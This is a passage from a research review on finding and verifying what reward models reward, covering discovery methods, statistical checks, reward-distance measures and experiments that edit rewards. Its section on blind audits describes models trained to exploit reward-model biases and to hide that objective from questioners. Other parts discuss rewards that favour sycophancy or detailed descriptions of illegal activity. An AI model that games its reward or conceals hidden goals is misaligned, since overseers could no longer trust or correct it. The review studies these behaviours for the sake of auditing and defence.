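This is better evidence for open-ended search than the comparison with Fixed-15, but the fixed list was a weak baseline. On FsfairX, adding a predefined attribute raised the reward only 27% of the time, below the roughly 50% expected if the reward changed at random. This is probably because a language model first checks whether the description fits the higher-scoring response clearly better than the lower-scoring one. If it does not, the procedure makes no edit and appears to count the explanation as a failure.

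Broad attributes will often fail this check. For instance, two responses may be equally clear, or the more verbose one may have the lower score. A judge rated whether explanations described the difference in the right direction. On FsfairX, predefined attributes scored 0.49 out of 2, and GPT-4o's own explanations scored 1.23.

Of the predefined attributes that passed the removal test, 74% also passed the addition test, not much lower than the 82% for GPT-4o's own explanations. Much of the overall gap therefore seems to come from attributes that are too broad to describe a particular pair. A rubric with specific entries, such as "states the answer in the first sentence", could avoid some of this problem. A fairer test would have GPT-4o choose from a fixed list of such entries, perhaps the 15 general preferences that He and colleagues extracted from their explainer's output.

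Predefined attributes came much closer to GPT-4o's open-ended explanations at predicting which response had the higher reward. On FsfairX, they were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the explanations. On the other two reward models, they were 7 and 3 points behind. So a fixed list can predict a reward model's choices nearly as well as open-ended explanations do, even when it is much worse at identifying what would change the score.

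### An objective that nobody would list

Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B rewards triple spaces, which is the clearest case of an objective that a rubric author would miss. On new questions about politics, tripling the spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which language model rewrote the answer. The judge preferred the version with triple spaces only 2% of the time.

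A rubric author who thought to list triple spacing could still easily have missed its effect. No sampled answer had triple spaces, so only rewritten responses could reveal the effect, which also varies greatly by topic. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 points on requests to affirm a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 3.68 points on requests for a workplace email. The average effect across all 20 topics was 0.07 points because the increases and decreases nearly canceled out.

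This problem affects any list of fixed length. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a proof that for every finite set of criteria there is some reward that the criteria cannot predict at all. For example, a rubric about detail and politeness could not predict a reward that depended only on spacing. The proof also applies to a discovered list once the search has stopped, but a discovery method can resume the search when its list fits the reward badly.

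Even if no policy ever writes with triple spaces, the example shows that reward models can have preferences people would not guess. Chen and colleagues' study cannot show this because its judge checked only for familiar kinds of harm.

### What a search can get wrong

A search that tests many candidates will find some that appear to matter by chance. In their main runs, Wang and colleagues tested up to 320 attributes on each of 20 topics, or up to 6,400 in total. If none of those 6,400 had any effect, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 320 false positives. They therefore retested the attributes that passed on new prompts and corrected for the number of tests. Of the 17 attributes that reached the final and strictest test, 4 failed to show a reliable effect on the reward, even though all 17 had passed an earlier round of validation.

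Obj-Disco has less protection against chance findings, because it does not test whether a candidate's improvement in fit is statistically significant.

A search can also overlook a known harm that a fixed rubric would measure in every run. Obj-Disco reports such a harm only if the proposer suggests it, it fits better than the other candidates in its round, and it passes the acceptance tests. If the harm is not reported, the developer cannot tell which of these conditions it failed to meet.

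However, a fixed rubric's usefulness depends on its entries. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy safety criteria by adding standard disclaimers, and style criteria by using heavy formatting. An entry such as "includes a safety warning" could therefore make a reward look cautious even if the reward also favours dangerous instructions. An entry such as "gives instructions that would help someone commit a crime" would measure the harm itself.

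### A fixed core with a search on its residual

The two approaches can be combined:

1. Write a fixed core of objectives to measure every time. It should include serious harms and well-known biases, such as length and sycophancy.
2. Fit the core to the reward and calculate the residual.
3. Search for objectives that explain the residual. Where possible, include a method that writes its own test cases, because existing answers may not contain the behaviour.
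4. Test each new objective on fresh prompts with counterfactual pairs, correcting for the number of candidates tried.
5. Add the objectives that pass to the core, and save their exact wording and scoring guides.

Obj-Disco would need only small changes to do this, because it could start with the core instead of an empty list.

It would also have to allow negative weights for the core, because a safety check has to distinguish a reward that ignores refusals from one that penalises them. Obj-Disco normally requires weights of zero or more, so an entry such as "refuses to help with crimes" would get a weight of zero in both cases.

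The core list of objectives should stay fairly short. When an objective is missing from the list, its effect can be attributed to a listed one, as in the earlier example with detail and permissiveness, which leaves little residual for the search to explain. Counterfactual pairs can help the search separate the two objectives.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does something similar with rubrics used as rewards. It starts with human-written rubrics and adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses. Many of the added criteria concerned evidence, practicality and attempts to exploit the rubric. One required responses to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which the people who wrote the original rubrics may not have thought to forbid before seeing a policy do it.

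Some evidence also suggests that such updates help. *RARE* (2026) took a policy partway through training on open-ended writing and trained two copies for 20 more steps, one with the original rubric and one with a rubric revised based on recent outputs. GPT-5.4 graded both copies on a separate, fixed set of metrics. The copy with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. The experiment covered three starting checkpoints and only a short period of training. Because the rubrics served as rewards, it shows that revision can improve a policy but does not test whether a revised list describes an existing reward more accurately.

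*RARE* could measure the improvement because the final metrics stayed the same. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that a score based on changing criteria may rise because the criteria changed. The survey suggests keeping broad criteria such as factuality and safety permanently and updating more specific ones as training progresses. For an analysis of rewards, that means numbering each version of the core and rescoring older reward models whenever the core grows. For example, if a new version adds "invents quotations from officials", the developer can check whether last year's reward model had the same preference.

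## How are discovered objectives checked?

A discovered list of objectives may fit the data by luck, omit an objective that matters, or predict the reward well under misleading names. No single check covers all of these errors. Predicting new scores mainly tests whether the fit was luck, and running the method on rewards with known objectives shows what it misses. Retraining tests whether the list works as a reward, and user studies test whether people understand it. Blind audits test whether investigators can find a deliberately hidden objective.

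### Prediction on data the search has not used

Suppose a search produces 18 candidate objectives, none of which affects the reward, and measures how well each one fits 100 responses. Each candidate's correlation with the residual will usually be within about 0.1 of zero. But the search keeps the best candidate, whose correlation will typically be about 0.18, so it appears to explain 3% of the residual. With 1,000 such candidates, the best would appear to explain about 10%. Neither would explain anything on new responses. This is selection bias, which arises because the search uses the same responses to choose the best candidate and to measure its fit.

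An analyst needs three sets of data: one for fitting the weights, one for choosing between candidates, and one that stays unused until the list of objectives is final.

Obj-Disco has only the first two. Chen and colleagues fit the weights on the earlier checkpoints and describe the last checkpoint as a held-out test set, but they use its error to choose the objectives, so that error is too optimistic by the time the list is complete. The checkpoints also answer the same prompts, so a candidate that matches the reward by luck at step 375 will probably still match it at step 500. At the end of a run, they recalculate the weights on 100 random prompts. This makes the weights fairer, but an objective stays on the list unless its new weight is zero.

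Wang and colleagues held out more data for their evolutionary search, using separate prompts for validation and the final test. They committed to the 17 candidates before running the final test, then published all 17 results, including the failures.

At both stages they used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Reserving data makes the correction much smaller, because the multiplier is the number of candidates tested on the reserved data, not the hundreds that the search tried on other prompts.

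In the final test, each attribute had three p-values, one for each language model that rewrote the responses. Wang and colleagues took the middle one, doubled it, multiplied it by 17, and required the result to be below 0.01. An attribute could pass only if the p-values for at least two of the rewriters were low enough to meet this threshold.

Testing the attributes with three rewriting models exposed one failure. On requests for TikTok ideas, long bullet points raised the reward by 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini did the rewriting, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 points with the other two models. Wang and colleagues had used only GPT-5-mini for rewriting during the search. Its rewrites also produced the largest increase in reward for 12 of the 17 attributes, compared with about six expected by chance. Selection bias would produce this pattern, although GPT-5-mini may instead make stronger edits.

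The final test also distinguished a real preference from a fault. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 points with all three rewriters, so the reward model does favour the phrase. But the judge preferred each version half the time, so there is no evidence that the phrase makes answers worse.

When two objectives are correlated, a discovery method can attribute the effect of one to the other. New data of the same kind cannot reveal this error, because the objectives will still be correlated. Counterfactual pairs can help, as can testing the method on a reward whose objectives are already known.

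### Planted objectives

Nobody has a correct list of a real reward's objectives to compare with the discovered list. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the reward themselves.

Chen and colleagues planted three objectives in the reward for each of two tasks. The objectives were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language for summaries of Reddit posts, and thoroughness, clarity and ethical behaviour for dialogue. A judge scored each response on the three objectives for its task, and the reward was the average of the scores.

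Because the three true objectives are known, an analyst could count how many of them each run finds and how many false ones it adds, and check whether the weights are close to one-third. Chen and colleagues mainly report Model-Fit instead. They also give one example list for dialogue, described earlier, with three correct objectives and two extra ones, but a single list is not enough to calculate a success rate.

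These rewards are also easier to explain than real ones, because each is a sum of judge scores for short phrases, the same kind of formula that Obj-Disco fits. In the experiments with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, GPT-4.1-mini scored the planted objectives and GPT-4o-mini scored the discovered ones. Two models from the same company may well interpret a word like "thoroughness" in the same way.

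For a third reward, closer to those used in practice, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons that favoured the friendlier, wittier and funnier response, "like a close friend". The intended objective is known, but the reward model is a neural network that may have learned other preferences from the data.

Wang and colleagues planted biases in an existing reward model. They chose three traits that a simple text search can detect: opening with a filler such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. The altered reward was

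r(x, y) + b × A(x, y) + random noise,

where A is 1 if the response has the trait and 0 otherwise. The noise stood in for everything else that might affect the score. The same reward model also played the part of the judge, but with b subtracted instead of added, so that the two disagreed about the trait. Wang and colleagues then checked whether the proposer suggested the trait after reading sampled responses and their rewards.

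The proposer's success depended strongly on how common the trait was, and was highest when a good share of the responses had the trait and a good share lacked it. To discover that a reward favors lists, for example, the proposer needs some answers with lists to describe and some without to compare them against. The success rates are uncertain because each comes from only ten attempts. With five successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

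The result for the "Sure" opening is less reassuring than it first appears, because the proposer often suggested the right trait even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. The rewards contained little information about the trait in those cases, so the proposer must have relied on something else. Wang and colleagues conclude that it also suggests traits that do not separate high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. It may mention whatever stands out, or draw on what language models have already learned about chatbot habits. Either way, it would probably do worse at finding a planted trait that was obscure or hard to notice.

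The experiment also tested only the first stage of the search, so it does not show whether the later stages would have kept the correct suggestion. A fuller test would run the whole search on unfamiliar traits and include some rewards with nothing planted in them to measure the false-alarm rate.

### Retraining on the discovered reward

Another check is to train a new policy on the discovered reward. Chen and colleagues do this to calculate Model-Fit, the average original reward that this policy earns divided by the average earned by the policy trained on the original reward. If the discovered reward has captured what matters, Model-Fit should be close to 1.

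This is a harder test than predicting the rewards of existing responses, because training changes the responses. For instance, a policy may learn to repeat the user's question in great detail because the judge gives such responses high scores. If the original reward model gives them low scores, the policy will earn less of the original reward, even if the discovered reward fitted the old responses well.

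Chen and colleagues measured Model-Fit in 16 settings. Half used the planted rewards for summaries and dialogue, with PPO or GRPO as the training algorithm. The other half used the reward model for humour, DeBERTaV3 on two datasets, and a Skywork model, all with GRPO. They tried each combination with two starting models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The baselines were Zero-Shot and Iter-Filter, which also appeared in the 34-trial study.

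Obj-Disco was the only method whose Model-Fit, averaged over six trials, consistently exceeded 0.9 in the eight settings in the main text. It also outscored the baselines in most of the eight appendix settings. Zero-Shot sometimes came close but varied more between trials. The consistency across tasks, algorithms and models is good evidence that training on Obj-Disco's lists produces policies that score highly on the original reward.

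A Model-Fit of 0.9 is weak evidence that the discovered objectives capture 90% of the reward. Suppose the starting model earns an average of 8, the policy trained on the original reward earns 10, and the policy trained on the discovered reward earns 9. Model-Fit is 9/10, or 0.9, but training on the discovered reward produced only half of the improvement. The starting model would already have a Model-Fit of 0.8.

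The result also changes if somebody adds a constant to every score:

| Change to every score | Starting model | Trained on discovered reward | Trained on original reward | Model-Fit | Model-Fit of the starting model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Add 10 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 50% |
| Subtract 12 | −4 | −3 | −2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 50% |

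In the last row, the untrained model appears to be the best of the three. Reward models can give negative scores, so this could happen in practice.

The constant is arbitrary for any reward model trained only on comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that the constant is not arbitrary for a reward model trained to predict numerical ratings, because shifting its predictions would move them away from the ratings. The planted rewards also have a meaningful zero, because they are averages of judge scores. But Model-Fit could still be high for these rewards if the starting model was already fairly thorough, ethical and clear.

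The share of improvement in the last column solves both problems. It is

(trained on discovered − starting model) / (trained on original − starting model),

and it stays the same when the scores are shifted or multiplied by a positive number. It does become unreliable when training on the original reward improves the score only slightly, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Model-Fit is also insensitive to objectives with small weights. The first published list for the helpfulness reward has weights of 0.35 for practical advice, 0.27 for length and 0.08 for permissiveness about illegal acts. If this were the exact reward, the highest possible score would be 0.70. A policy trained only on the first two objectives could earn at least 0.62, giving a Model-Fit of 0.89 or more. A list of just those two objectives would therefore pass, even though it omits permissiveness about illegal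 acts, which a safety team would most want to know about.

### Comparing the rewards directly

Robotics and game-playing researchers, who met the same difficulty earlier, often judged a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward looks bad under this test if the training algorithm fails, and that a bad one can look good if its errors make no difference in the test environment.

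In one example, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. An agent trained on this reward still goes to A, so retraining does not expose the error. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome for the user. A discovered reward could fail in the same way when a developer reuses it with new prompts or a different starting model.

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the two rewards without training an agent. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, such as a bonus for reaching some state that the agent always pays back later. For a chatbot that writes a single response, this amounts to removing any number that depends only on the prompt. The calculation is then:

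1. For each prompt, subtract the average score from the score of every response. Do this separately for the two rewards.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted scores.
3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the adjusted scores match perfectly apart from their scale, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and the learned rewards are 3, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average of 2 gives (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0), which have a correlation of 0.5, so the distance is also 0.5. An agent trained on the learned reward would have a Model-Fit of 1.

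Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the reward lost by optimising the wrong function. The limit also depends on the responses used in the comparison, because it is proportional to K, the largest ratio between how often a trained policy produces an outcome and how often that outcome appears in the test data. If the trained policy writes ten-paragraph answers half the time and they make up 1% of the test data, K is at least 50 and the guarantee is weak. The test data should therefore include responses from trained policies as well as from the starting model.

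Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that the guarantee that matters most in practice is a limit on regret as a share of the range of rewards that policies could earn, which EPIC does not provide. Their alternative, Standardised Reward Comparison, puts each reward into a standard form that ignores shifts and other irrelevant differences, divides by the reward's overall size, and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all possible policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for that regret to be low.

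Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The EPIC distance correlated with regret at 0.778, and a comparable STARC measure at 0.856. Estimating a distance from samples was harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two rewards was about 0.9 when it should have been 0, probably because random errors can only increase the total. Exact opposites have a distance of 2 on this scale. The measure still ranked four test rewards in the expected order of distance from the true one.

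*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distance measures when the true rewards are available, because these don't require training a policy. An analyst explaining a reward model has the true rewards, since the original model supplies the scores that the list of objectives is meant to match. Reporting the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average score would take very little work and would not depend on an arbitrary zero point.

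Ignoring scale has a drawback for language models, however. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so it would push the policy further, yet EPIC and STARC treat the original and doubled rewards as equivalent. This could be one reason Model-Fit sometimes exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues attribute those values to random variation or to the size of the discovered objectives.

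All these measures compare numbers, so they cannot detect misleading objective names. In the earlier example, a large positive weight on "more engaging" and a negative one on "more conversational" reproduced the reward exactly. Those objectives would have a distance of 0 and, in principle, a Model-Fit of 1, but a reader would still misunderstand the reward.

### Three user studies

Chen and colleagues ran three studies with workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each study tested a different part of the claim that people can understand and use the discovered lists.

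In the first, 20 participants tried to identify an objective from examples. They saw four response trajectories and chose among four descriptions, one of which was the objective that Obj-Disco had found. They chose correctly 39.9% of the time when Obj-Disco had selected the trajectories, compared with the 25.5% mentioned earlier for random trajectories, which is about what guessing would give. Each condition had about 200 judgments, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

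The effect is real but small. If participants either recognised the objective or guessed at random, an accuracy of 39.9% means they recognised it about one time in five. The wrong answers should also have been fairly easy to reject, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them with instructions to make them unrelated to the correct one. Distinguishing "more detail" from "longer answers" would have been harder. The study tests only whether the examples communicate the phrase, so participants could have done well even if the phrase had nothing to do with the reward.

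In the second study, 16 participants compared policies. They read a response from a policy trained on an original reward model, then chose which of four other responses was most similar in style, tone and content. Three came from policies trained on the lists from Obj-Disco, Zero-Shot and Iter-Filter, and the fourth came from the untrained base model. There were 480 judgments:

| Source of the response | Chosen as most similar |
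|---|---|
| Obj-Disco policy | 35.6% |
| Zero-Shot policy | 27.1% |
| Base model | 20.6% |
| Iter-Filter policy | 16.7% |

This is the most relevant of the three studies because it compares behaviour without relying on the reward model's scores or a language model's judgment. Obj-Disco clearly beats the base model and Iter-Filter, but its lead over Zero-Shot is less certain. Chen and colleagues report a corrected p-value below 0.01, but each judgment could select only one response, so the natural comparison is between the roughly 171 judgments for Obj-Disco and the 130 for Zero-Shot. That gives a p-value of about 0.02, or 0.06 after correcting for three comparisons. Each participant also made about 30 judgments, so one person's taste for a certain style could influence many of them.

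The 35.6% result is hard to interpret without an upper limit. Participants chose a response from another source nearly two-thirds of the time, but language models give varied answers, so even a second response from the original policy might not have won every time. Including one would have shown how close that result is to the maximum.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a study of causality. The choice of training reward caused the differences between the policies, so the results are evidence about each list as a whole, but they do not show which objectives on a list were responsible. If participants mainly noticed length, a list containing "more detail" could win regardless of its other objectives.

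The third study, mentioned earlier, compared people's scores with the judge's. Fifteen participants read an objective, its scoring guide and some examples, then rated responses from 1 to 10. Over 400 judgments, the correlation was 0.497. This is strong evidence of some agreement, but one set of scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the judge's errors, because Chen and colleagues do not report how well participants agreed with each other. If two people's scores also had a correlation of 0.5, the judge would be about as reliable as another person. However, the judge's correlation with participants combines different objectives, which could make the agreement look better than it is. People and the judge might agree that most responses are polite and few are funny, but disagree about which responses are funnier.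 Separate correlations for each objective would show whether this happens, and might help identify phrases that should not be on a list.

### Blind audits

In all the checks above, the researchers who ran the method also designed the test. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other groups, who do not know the objective, try to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an auditing game with four teams in 2025. They had trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used for RLHF, and to hide this. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

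Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model built on Llama 3.3 70B so that other researchers could test auditing methods on it. They trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned from synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for unnecessary decimal places.
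2. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and scored them by how many of the biases they exploited. They used direct preference optimisation to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.
3. Claude tried to persuade the model to reveal its objective, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that concealed it.

Before the third stage, automated questioning often got the model to admit what it was doing. Afterwards, the model almost never admitted it, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Two less direct techniques, having the model write the user's side of the conversation and having it continue a text about an assistant, also failed. In the original game's model, these techniques had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

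Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that another company had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One feature became active when the model exploited many of the biases, from recommending films to encouraging people to vote, but it also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. They did not run a new game with human teams, so they do not know whether finding this feature would have led anyone to the objective.

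Both projects test inference about a model rather than about a reward, and the replication shows the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues removed every second-stage training example in which any of five chosen biases was relevant. The scores therefore contained no information about those five biases, yet the training made the model exploit them more often. A perfect analysis of the scores would have listed the other biases and missed these five. The model had learned something more general from the combination of documents and training, roughly "do whatever reward models favour".

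Conversely, discovering what a model is trying to do does not show that a team can work out what a reward model scores highly, because the same behaviour can come from different rewards or from earlier training.

In a blind test of reward analysis, one group would plant preferences in a reward model and another would run the discovery method without knowing them. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each planted the objectives and ran the searches themselves. This makes it harder to rule out the influence of hints in the set-up, such as sample objectives in Obj-Disco's instructions that closely resemble the planted ones.

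## Does editing a discovered objective change what a model learns?

Suppose a discovered list gives a large weight to "agree with the user". If the list is right, a developer who sets that weight to zero and retrains should get a model that agrees with users less often and otherwise behaves much as before. This is the most demanding test of a list because it checks one entry at a time. A list with misleading names can still predict scores well and have a high Model-Fit, but editing a misnamed entry will change the wrong behaviour.

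When Sodhi and colleagues published ARGO, their method for learning rubrics, in March 2026, they wrote that it was unclear how reliably a developer could get a better policy by editing a criterion in a learned rubric. They also described the experiment that would settle this, in which a developer edits the rubric, trains a policy with a judge that uses the edited version, and measures whether the targeted behaviour changes without new failures.

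### Patching a harmful objective

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one, using the public helpfulness reward from their study of harmful objectives. In one run, Obj-Disco had found an objective that favoured detailed descriptions of illegal activity, with more weight than anything else on the list. They replaced it with "reduce facilitation of illegal or harmful advice", kept the other objectives, and trained a new policy on the result. They then ran Obj-Disco ten times on the new policy, and none of the runs found a misaligned objective. The table shows the original list and a typical list from after the patch:

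| Before the patch | Weight | After the patch | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhance response relevance and factual informativeness | 0.24 | Increase response detail and explanatory depth | 0.18 |
| Increase explicitness and directness in responses | 0.06 | Enhance factual correctness and avoidance of private information | 0.39 |
| Increase detail and elaboration in illegal activity descriptions | 0.52 | Reduce generation of offensive or harmful language | 0.31 |

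Obj-Disco was used both to find the misaligned objective and to check whether the edit had removed it. On the original reward, it found no misaligned objective in about four runs in ten, so a single clean run after the edit would mean little. Ten clean runs are much better evidence. If the harmful incentive had survived at full strength and the runs were independent, the chance of missing it every time would be about 1 in 7,000. But a weaker incentive could be missed more easily. If each run had a 25% chance of finding it, all ten would miss it about 6% of the time. The runs also share a method, so all ten could miss a harm that the proposer tends not to propose.

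A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues replaced the harmful objective with its opposite. Rewarding a model for avoiding harmful advice would probably make it less harmful even if the original diagnosis had been wrong, so deleting the objective would have been a better test. The experiment also needs a comparison policy trained on the unedited list, because replacing the original reward model with a few weighted phrases could itself change the policy's behaviour. Counting harmful answers before and after the patch would have measured the result without relying on Obj-Disco.

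### Changing weights in a reward built from a constitution

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested editing much more thoroughly, although they wrote their list in advance instead of discovering it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Each item covers one behaviour and runs in one direction, so changing its weight has a clear meaning. For example, liberal and conservative argument are separate items, because a single scale for political balance could not distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

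Some behaviours are hard to judge from one answer. For example, praise for a poem may be sycophantic or deserved. To test for sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the model, and checks whether the assessment changed.

Many of the 329 items rarely applied to the test prompts, so the researchers used 89. Three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored candidate answers on these items and, when given the constitution, ranked the same answers. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the scores to the rankings, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that handles more than two responses.

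To test an edit, they changed a few weights and used the new reward to pick the best answer to each prompt from a fixed pool of candidates. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate those picks. The prompts, candidates and training settings stayed the same for every version of an edit.

**Political lean.** For the first edit, the new reward was

r + (s/2) × σ × (conservative argument − liberal argument),

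where r is the original reward, σ is its standard deviation across the candidates, and s sets the size and direction of the edit. As s increased, all three models gave more conservative answers. The shift also appeared on seven topics that the researchers had kept out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. Gemma and Qwen could reach or pass both ends of the range that the researchers found among existing models.

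**Helpfulness.** The second edit raised the weights on four items, such as treating the user as an intelligent adult and engaging with the user's final goals, and did not change any item about harm. The models became more helpful and also more harmful. This is partly because the prompts came from a dataset of risky requests, and the researchers chose cases where people had judged the more helpful response to be less safe. On these prompts, a model could hardly improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

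**Sycophancy.** Gemma's fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers then penalised both sycophancy and its opposite, bending away from what the user wants to hear. They asked each model to rate the same text after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models, including on arguments, a type of text not in the training data. Some of the gap remained even under the strongest penalty, which the researchers attribute partly to grading errors.

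The side effects were modest. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness. Raising the helpfulness weights mostly preserved the models' order from liberal to conservative but made some of the most conservative ones more liberal, especially versions of Gemma. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, stayed fairly stable. On an instruction-following test, Gemma generally scored higher than it did before fine-tuning, while Qwen and GPT-OSS scored lower. These differences appeared across many weight settings, so they probably came from fine-tuning in general rather than from a particular edit.

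This is good evidence that a developer can change one behaviour by changing a few weights, but the training method made the change easier. The researchers created the candidates to vary along the dimensions they planned to edit. For example, some political candidates came from an instruction to argue modestly for the left and strongly for the right. An edit that favours conservative argument will select such answers, so we should expect a model that imitates them to become more conservative. The results on excluded topics and the limited side effects are more informative. A policy trained by reinforcement learning writes its own answers, so it can also find ways to earn reward that are absent from any prepared pool. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well their reward would work under that kind of training.

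They also tested whether a rubric can keep a bias out of a reward. In a job recommendation task, they altered a growing share of the preference data to favour stereotypical choices, such as recommending a job held mostly by women to someone with a woman's name. GPT-OSS policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations as the share grew, and the bias spread to film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric reward changed little. The rubric has an item for whether people are treated differently by gender, but none for which gender benefits, so it cannot directly represent a preference for stereotypes.

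Part of this difference may come from the data. The researchers fitted the rubric reward to 200 job comparisons and unaltered rankings from the other three subjects, but they fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on 400 job comparisons only. An ordinary reward model trained on the same mix of data as the rubric reward might have learned less of the bias.

### Repairing the reward model

Developers can also edit the reward model itself. He et al. used RewardExplainer, their model for explaining individual comparisons, to look for behaviours that raised the reward but seemed unrelated to quality. They took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, and rewrote the rejected response to display one of these behaviours. After checking that the preferred response was still better, they fine-tuned the reward model to score it above the rewritten one. This trains the reward model not to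 treat the behaviour alone as a sign of a good answer.

He and colleagues report that the repaired reward models were less susceptible to superficial features in tests and largely kept their general ability to judge answers. This is encouraging because the biases were found by a search, not taken from a fixed list. But the tests only measure how a reward model scores existing responses, so they do not show what a policy trained on it would learn.

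Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit a reward model without retraining it. Their attributes are predefined and include length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. The method applies to reward models that compute the score as a weighted sum of their final activations, with weights w. For each attribute, it estimates a direction C in which the activations vary with the attribute, then replaces w with

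w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C.

With λ = 1, moving the activations along C no longer changes the reward. Smaller values leave some of the effect. BiasReducer sets λ separately for each attribute, subject to a limit on how much accuracy the reward model may lose on ordinary comparisons. For each new dataset, it selects the attributes that appear to influence the scores most, without using data on which responses people preferred.

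Averaged over five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised accuracy on three tests of bias:

| Test | Original | Edited | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% | 8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% | 6.9 |

The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which consists of pairs in which style conflicts with what people preferred. The original reward models did worse than chance on these pairs, and the edited models averaged about chance. The edits removed much of a misleading preference, but on average they did not enable the models to identify the better answer.

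Unlike the tests of RewardExplainer's repairs, this study also trained policies. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models with the original and edited versions of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the answers for quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy:

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
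|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting model) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting model) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original reward made both policies wordier and more sycophantic, and the edit prevented most or all of this without lowering the quality rating. The effects of editing a reward model can therefore carry over to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. However, RM-Mistral-7B was a favourable choice because it had the largest gains of the five on two of the three tests. The policy evaluation also covered behaviours that the edits were meant to reduce and general quality, but did not separately measure factual accuracy or whether the policies had become overconfident.

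### When a correction moves the problem

Those two measurements turn out to matter. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one bias can redirect training towards another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a strong public reward model, but subtracted a penalty for length:

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a less reliable sign of correctness. The probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% is no better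 than guessing. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Without the length penalty, training left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that this happened because the reward model favoured confident answers. A model trained to be brief may drop its caveats and work through questions less carefully, which could lower accuracy even if the reward model did not favour confidence. The researchers also set the penalty by hand instead of matching it to how much the reward model favoured length, so it may have overcorrected.

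A simple example shows how a correct edit can still cause this problem. Suppose a reward is

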